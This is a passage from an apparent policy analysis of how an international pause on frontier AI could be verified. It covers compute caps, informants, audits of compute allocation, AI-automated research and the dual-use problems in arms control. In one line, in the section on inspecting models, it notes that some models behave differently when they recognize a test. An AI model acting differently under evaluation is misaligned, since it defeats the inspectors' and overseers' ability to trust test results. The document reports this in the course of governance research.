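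These rates apply when thousands of people work openly on better methods. A pause that also banned such research would slow progress. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making the research a crime would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, at 10 percent of the effort the fall from 10,000 chips to 1,000 would take 21 years instead of 2.1, or 5.6 years instead of 7 months. A research ban could therefore save the agreement even at the highest estimated rate, but only if states mostly obeyed it.

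### How much computing power a new idea takes

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measures how many, using 36 pretraining innovations that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used in all the original paper's experiments and recorded the hardware.

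The amounts of computation were often tiny. The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one eight-chip machine. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its capacity could do the same in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed many chips at once, because they were meant to make large clusters work efficiently.

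Barnett found that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations if they had been limited to eight H100s, or to the computation that trained the 2019 model GPT-2. Barnett concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Counting innovations gives them all equal weight, even though some are more valuable than others. Here that makes the cap look more effective than it is, because the transformer, which accounts for most of the measured gains at large scale, fell below the cap. It was among the innovations that took the least compute to test.

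The study doesn't count failed experiments, though, or the computation that others later spent checking whether an idea worked in bigger models. The successful experiments alone would need very few chips, but nobody knows in advance which ones will succeed. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use computation more sparingly, and might look for methods suited to small clusters.

Experiments are also getting larger. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the amount grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and hardware capacity by a factor of 2.1. If both trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations, or a month of work on about 1,000 H100s. A cap might then slow research more. But a cluster of 1,000 chips is a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably recognize, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster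 of eight chips.

### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

If the experiments are hard to see, inspectors can watch the people, the code and the models instead. Scher's paper, from the institute that drafted the treaty against superintelligence, lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a ban on research. It sorts them by what they target and ranks them informally within each group, weighing likely effectiveness against cost, intrusiveness and difficulty.

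| Target | Mechanisms | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers |
| Declared organizations doing related work | 12 | Software that reviews code for forbidden research |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research |

Five of the 28, including the whole last group, would give other states more confidence even though they are not verification in the usual sense.

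Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. An American program pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for an informant's family. Probably tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI, few enough that inspectors could interview many of them and intelligence agencies could notice when a group of them disappears from public work.

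How much this helps depends on the size of the secret team. Deterrence requires a 32 percent chance of exposure. For a team of 50, each member's yearly chance of reporting the project would have to rise from the 1 in 1,000 assumed earlier to about 1 in 130. Rewards and asylum might achieve that in some countries, though a state can choose its most loyal researchers and watch their families.

For declared organizations, Scher favors automated checks of code and of what AI models are being asked to do. These checks could report only possible violations, so inspectors would not have to read everything a company writes. Scher ranks human auditors next. They have a precedent in nuclear power, where the United States has stationed resident inspectors at every plant since 1978.

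The review of training runs is the most interesting proposal in game-theoretic terms because it could expose secret research when a state tries to use it at scale. A state might invent a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would want to apply the method on a large cluster, which inspectors would be monitoring under the treaty. They could check whether each run used only methods that were already known or that had no bearing on frontier AI. The state would have to risk exposure or use its discovery only on the hidden chips. The review would no longer be an effective check if those chips were enough to train frontier AI with the new method.

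Inspectors could also test models for improvements that permitted methods can't explain. A large unexplained gain would be evidence of forbidden research even if the research left no other trace. But the state would have to hand over the model, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Scher would treat a surprising score only as a reason to investigate.

### When AI does the research

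Many of these checks rely on human researchers, whose absence can be noticed and who can be interviewed or persuaded to talk. AI is already taking over some of their work. METR examined Anthropic from inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, while Anthropic says it may do so imminently.

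A secret program that needed five people instead of 50 would be much safer from informants. For it to have a 32 percent chance of exposure in a year, each of the five would need about a 1 in 14 chance of reporting it. Nobody would notice five missing researchers, either. A state can copy an AI that does research as easily as any other file, and Barnett's *The Closing Window* notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. Nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy of such a model has been deleted. Barnett therefore thinks that once these models exist, a treaty would have to monitor what chips are running as well as what they are training, which is much harder.

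But AIs that do research need chips to think as well as to run experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power 0.45. A secret program with as many researchers as a leading laboratory but 1 percent of its chips would advance at 13 percent of the laboratory's speed. If the laboratory cuts its computing needs threefold each year, the program would take about 17 years to cut its own tenfold. To make up for the missing chips with labor alone, the program would need 43 times as many researchers. A state could never hide that many people. It could perhaps run that many copies of an AI, but the copies would use chips the program can't spare.

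Tadepalli uses the formula to dispute METR's figure of 80 percent. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and allowing for those chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli concludes that this strengthens the case for restricting research computing. The formula is only one way to model the relationship, and its results depend heavily on the exponents. If labor had a larger exponent, a company could make more progress with a small number of chips.

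Scher also argues that reading everything an AI writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a person writes. At declared sites, this could make automated research easier to supervise than human research. It makes little difference at undeclared sites, and once AI can do the research, a secret data center may be all a cheater needs. Scher regards secret data centers as the hardest part of the problem.

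### Whether the window is closing

*The Closing Window* argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Barnett lists 15 ways this might happen and classes one of them, continued algorithmic progress, as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can take back a published method. Governments may also get no warning, because nobody knows how efficient training can become before limits on computing stop working, or which model will be the first that can automate research. Barnett concludes that governments should act early by finding existing chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few countries, developing monitoring equipment, requiring companies to report on capabilities, and starting talks between Washington and Beijing.

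The slow development of monitoring equipment supports this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. In the fastest case, 5.5 years, algorithmic progress of 3 times a year would reduce the number of chips needed for a 10,000-chip project to 24. At 1.5 times a year, the project would still need about 1,100.

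The opposing argument is that important research will continue to need large experiments. Scher, although a colleague of Barnett's, supports this with reports from people in the industry that many ideas look good in small tests and fail in large ones, so a team that wants to advance the frontier has to run bigger and more visible experiments. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the most valuable methods showed their full benefit only at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this point to automated research. If new methods help only with enough training computation, even a sudden leap in their quality would not bring a matching leap in capability until enough chips had accumulated.

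Davidson thinks this effect is small. Companies probably measure progress every few months, and training runs don't grow enough in that time to inflate the figures much. But Davidson is asking what a company could achieve if its supply of chips stopped growing, whereas a cheat has to work with far fewer chips than the leading companies already use. The loss from working at small scale could therefore be much larger. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a method that saves a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ operations saves only a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰.

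Barnett has the stronger argument about ideas, because the transformer shows that a very small experiment can produce a very important idea. The evidence on exploiting ideas favors the other side, but it comes mostly from small models and from methods published before 2024. It is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning, which may scale differently. If both sides are right, a pause could last a few years because exploiting ideas would still require large training runs, but it would fail once those runs became small enough to hide.

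Companies already have much of the data that would narrow the disagreement. Davidson asks them to report how well their newest methods perform with the previous year's computing power. To inform a treaty, they would need to repeat the test at the scale of a cluster that a state could hide, such as 1,000 chips, and include reinforcement learning. If the gain at that scale were below 1.6 times a year, searches for clusters of that size could still support a five-year pause. If the gain were 10 times a year, a project that needed 10,000 chips would need only 1,000 a year later.

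Records of failed experiments would show how much computation a discovery takes, and how often an idea that works on eight chips still works on 8,000. A direct trial would be better. A government could give a good team a fixed number of chips and the best available AI, have the team work for a year without access to larger clusters, and then test its new methods in a full-sized run.

Companies have reasons to keep such data private. METR's team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Even with that evidence, the team's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. Inspectors from a rival state would probably see less, and the figures they most needed would also help that state build better AI.

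## Whether forbidden AI work can be told from permitted work

Even if inspectors have found every data center in a country and can see that all of them are busy, they still have to work out whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The government can always claim that a declared site is serving customers, whereas it would have little defense if a secret cluster came to light.

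### Seeing more without learning more

Better searching works against concealment because each extra satellite or informant is another chance to find the hidden site, and finding it is strong evidence of cheating. Searching helps less when the site is known but its work is ambiguous. Suppose a declared data center is 99 percent likely to be running at full load if its operator is cheating and 90 percent likely if the operator is complying. Seeing it busy then raises a 10 percent suspicion of cheating only to 11 percent. Further satellite pictures would show the same busy site in either case, so after a hundred of them the suspicion is still 11 percent.

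If monitors treated every busy cluster as suspicious, honest states would set off alarms about as often as cheating states, and punishment would deter cheating no better than it does for research that leaves no trace. Monitors need other evidence, such as records of what ran on the chips, and they usually need the other side's help to get it.

### Vaynman and Volpe's four zones

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain much of the record of arms control by two properties of a technology. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions are developed differently, how states deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. The harder the two are to tell apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs.

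Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much monitoring reveals. An inspector at a nuclear reactor learns mostly about reactors, but one at a drone factory could learn about many other weapons and products, which makes the trade-off between transparency and security worse.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed over time and appear more than once, so there are 29 cases.

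| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles (2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970) | Inspection reveals too much, but states need less of it (16 cases, including warships and artillery) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need intrusive inspection but can tolerate it (6 cases, including nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" (5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970) |

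The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale.

Anti-satellite weapons show how talks can fail when forbidden and permitted technology are hard to tell apart. The superpowers tried to limit these weapons in three rounds of negotiations between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The shuttle's existence was no secret, but the Americans struggled to find a way for Moscow to check their claim that it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could in principle help, but that they might reveal enough about other space systems to be an unacceptable risk.

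Military and space rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet space program and missile force shared boosters and launch sites. American satellites could find the sites, but analysts could not separate the two programs, so the United States asked for inspections and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made the missile agreements of the 1970s easier to verify, whereas Coe and Vaynman had earlier credited better satellites. A 1971 American intelligence estimate favors the newer explanation because it cites differences between the rockets. But satellites were improving in the same years, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

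States accepted inspectors at nuclear plants even though these are as ambiguous as spacecraft, since the same equipment can enrich fuel for a power station or a bomb. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they mentioned no security risk outside the nuclear industry. They also saw a benefit in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

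These archival cases are better evidence than the counts. Vaynman and Volpe judged both properties themselves. One of the five cases in the dead zone produced an agreement, compared with three of the six in the neighboring zone, where the technology is ambiguous but has few uses. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Where AI belongs

AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone, and no treaty limits them. But they don't count the lack of treaties as support for their argument, because states would have gained little from restraint.

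In their conclusion, they nevertheless place AI in the dead zone and predict that attempts to control it will face insurmountable challenges. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any difference hidden in the code. They also expect states to refuse to show one another that code, because so many weapons and products will depend on AI.

This prediction is about the line between military and civilian use. A restraint agreement can avoid drawing that line by forbidding the same training runs to everyone. It can also limit chips, which inspectors can count without knowing their purpose. A treaty that only capped the number of chips would make AI similar to battleships, which were easy to recognize and had many uses, and which the great powers managed to limit.

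The problem returns if a treaty lets the chips run but permits only some uses, as Plan A would, and as would any pause that keeps AI services available. Where AI falls in the scheme therefore depends on what the treaty limits, and the versions that cost the economy least fall in the dead zone. Governments might move partly out of it by confining permitted training to a few sites that do nothing else. Inspectors there would learn less about banks, hospitals and armies than they would at a general-purpose data center.

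### Four lines that are hard to draw

A pause that keeps AI services running requires inspectors to tell training from serving customers. A large conventional training run ties thousands of chips together for weeks, while answering a customer's question takes only a few chips briefly, a difference inspectors can measure. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers because the model spends much of its time attempting practice tasks, which takes much the same computation as doing tasks for customers. Companies can also train on what their models write for customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count customer sessions that feed into training as work on capabilities.

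The line between safety research and capability research is harder to draw, because one experiment can serve both purposes. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, and admit that they have no precise definition.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err on the strict side. They point out that the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They would exempt narrow safety research and narrow product development, but suggest dropping these exemptions if they prove too hard to judge.

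Dropping the exemption for safety research because auditors can't recognize it could mean giving up a substantial reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that moves computing power from customers to safety research early on. In the main calibration, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with.

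A treaty has to distinguish civilian from military use only if it exempts one of them. Such an exemption would be hard to police, because an army could plan its supply routes with the same model that a delivery company uses. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) argues that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available, and that prohibiting particular uses is more promising.

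The last distinction is between a company's own work and work it does for its government. A state planning a breakout would probably turn to the companies that already have the chips and the researchers. Their records would show a research project under an employee's name, and the computation would not reveal who had ordered it. A treaty can forbid the work regardless of who orders it, but an accused government could still blame the company.

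### Logging every job

In a November 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that companies should regularly report how they divide their computing power among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors should check the reports. Lifland thinks nearly every proposal for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs this, because a company could use unmonitored chips to break any other rule. The auditors would check that the computing power they can see is used as the company reports, and that the company has no more that they can't see.

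A week later Dean and Larsen described the procedure. Every job on a company's chips would go into a database with the hours it took, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and data, and links to any further jobs they started. For work that a model does for customers or staff, the log would record which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the output went into training. The log would also keep the conversation, unless the customer's contract forbade storing it.

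AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and estimate how many chips were idle. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result before and after a company slows its research.

| Use of computing power | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
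| Customer sessions used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capability work, with each project's chance of being chosen proportional to the computing power it used.

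The value of this sample depends on how well reviewers can judge a project. Suppose 6 of the 11 points reported as other research were really capability research, so that about 16 of the 30 sampled projects were mislabeled. If reviewers objected to 40 percent of the mislabeled projects and 20 percent of the correctly labeled ones, and ten objections triggered an alarm, a cheating company would trigger it 45 percent of the time and an honest one 6 percent. With joint punishment and the running payoffs, alarms this accurate support an average payoff of 2.39. But an honest company that reported every two weeks would have an 81 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. And if reviewers objected to both kinds of project equally often, even a sample of 3,000 could not distinguish a cheating company from an honest one.

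Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error within about 6 percent even then, but this is a forecast about a proposed system. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and in the blog version (Larsen and Dean, 2026) they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

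Some of the groundwork for auditing compute use exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, included a snapshot of the company's compute allocation and a plan for embedded outside evaluators to verify such figures. However, Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably isn't used for frontier AI, so a treaty would have to extend the audits well beyond the leading laboratories or find another way to monitor the rest.

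### What an error of 6 percent allows

Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. If an audit could miss 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent for that research. The audit would still be quite useful for enforcing the cap, because 21 percent is 40 percent more than the cap allows but less than a third of the 66 percent in the example without a slowdown.

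A full pause permits no capability work, and 6 percent of a company's chips is enough to run a research program. By the formula Tadepalli uses, a company that cut capability work from 66 to 6 percent of its chips but kept the same research workforce would still advance at about a third of its former speed.

The amounts are also large in absolute terms. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Six percent of that is about $2.4 billion, more than five times what the company spent on computing in 2023.

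China, for example, had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Six percent of that is 120,000, more than Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could easily hide at a single undeclared site. At 40 percent efficiency, that many chips could perform 10²⁷ operations, the highest of the proposed training limits, in about eight months. A fixed percentage also represents more computing power every year, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, as Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

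In Gan's model of a pause, cooperation would hold until about month 43 if a cheat could use 6 percent of its country's chips. A five-year pause needs cooperation to hold about ten months longer, which requires limiting a cheat to about 2 percent of the chips.

These are worst cases, which assume that all of the error is deliberate and goes to one project. Much of it would probably be honest confusion about small jobs, so an auditor could achieve more by examining the largest doubtful jobs closely than by reducing the average error.

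### Blaming the company

If auditors find a forbidden training run, the government can say that a company acted without its knowledge, that an engineer mislabeled the job, or that the run belonged to a permitted project. To maintain plausible deniability, the government only needs to create enough doubt to delay or prevent a response, even if its rival isn't convinced that it is innocent.

Doubt of this kind reduces deterrence just as missed violations do. If auditors have a 50 percent chance of finding a breakout in time, the other state has to act on more than 64 percent of the findings to keep the overall chance of a response above 32 percent. A cheating state would not be deterred if its excuses were accepted four times in ten. The other state may also be willing to accept a weak excuse because doing so postpones a dangerous race.

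Mislabeling is harder to excuse as an accident when it happens repeatedly. If an honest company mislabels one large job in 20, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of its five largest jobs are mislabeled is about 1 in 860. Each additional mislabeled job therefore strengthens the evidence of cheating, unlike additional pictures of a busy data center, because it would require a separate accident. But an honest company that had misread the definition of capability research might mislabel all five jobs for the same reason, so vague definitions help cheats even when auditors find every mislabeled job.

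A treaty can shorten disputes over responsibility by making each government answerable for all AI work on its territory. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 similarly makes states internationally responsible for what their private companies do in space. The drawback is that an honest government will sometimes be penalized for the actions of a company that deceived it. A fine or a quota cut might be tolerable in such a case, but if the other country responded by starting a race, both countries would suffer for one firm's conduct.

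The value of the disclosure proposals also depends on who is responsible for the cheating. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their figures through channels that punish misreporting, beginning with the safety frameworks that California law requires and later including financial disclosures. This gives executives a reason to check their own figures. Such disclosure would do little if the government had ordered the cheating, since the same government would decide whether to prosecute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, consider domestic measures of this general kind promising for international use, with some differences. One difference would have to be that the auditors answer to the rival state or to both states.

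### Rules that leave less to argue about

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states facing a technology in the dead zone should regulate behavior instead of capabilities. Other states can observe the effects of an attack even if they could not tell in advance what a system was for. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that these states can respond only after the damage. Responding afterward may be acceptable for a ban on particular military uses of AI, but it's no help against a breakout that would decide the contest.

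A bright-line limit forbids something that inspectors can recognize without knowing its purpose. CNAS finds that simple rules such as "no gas" have held better than ambiguous ones, partly because each side knows what to expect of the other. The clearest rule for AI would be to switch the chips off, so that any warm data center would be in violation, whatever it was computing. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty signed today would probably have to require this because the tools for checking workloads aren't ready. With those tools, the data centers could be turned back on.

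A milder bright line would let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those at least a year old. Auditors would have to establish which model was running, which is often easier than deciding what an experiment was for. They would still have to separate the company's own work from its customers' and account for all the chips. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps on research computing as about as good as this rule or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

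Under broad rules, states also give up benefits, which makes cheating more tempting. If each state lost 0.5 in services and research under a ban, C would fall from 2.5 to 2.0. The required detection probability would rise from 32 to 55 percent, or to 41 percent if a cheating state also had to forgo those benefits while pretending to comply. So the ban strengthens deterrence only if it makes violations easier to recognize by enough to outweigh this rise.

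A less burdensome option is to require a state to announce in advance what each large cluster is for. Any other use would be a violation, even if it would have been lawful elsewhere, so the state could not excuse a run by saying it belonged to some other permitted project. Governments could also make purposes visible in the hardware, much as silos came to distinguish missiles from space rockets, by leaving the fast chip-to-chip connections that large training runs need out of data centers built to serve customers. But companies could no longer move chips between training and serving customers as demand changed, and hurried operators would commit many technical violations unrelated to a breakout.

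The strictest remedy counts a job as forbidden unless the operator can show that it was permitted. Honest operators will sometimes be unable to show this, for instance because a customer's contract forbade keeping the records. Suppose honest operators succeed 80 percent of the time and cheats 30 percent. The rule then catches 70 percent of cheats and condemns 20 percent of honest operators. If the accuser had to prove guilt instead, auditors might catch 30 percent of cheats and condemn only 1 percent of honest operators.

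With joint punishment, very patient states would average 2.22 if the accused had to prove innocence and 2.48 if the accuser had to prove guilt. But if one missed breakout decided the contest and every alarm led to a permanent race, neither rule would deter cheating at a discount factor of 0.9. To deter it, requiring proof of innocence would have to catch 81 percent of cheats, because that rule raises so many false alarms, while requiring proof of guilt would have to catch 38 percent.

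A treaty could reverse the burden of proof but attach a smaller consequence to failing to meet it. An operator who couldn't justify a job would have to stop it until inspectors had examined it, but neither state would restart its program for that reason alone. This would halt 70 percent of the forbidden jobs that auditors questioned, but it would also interrupt 20 percent of the permitted ones.
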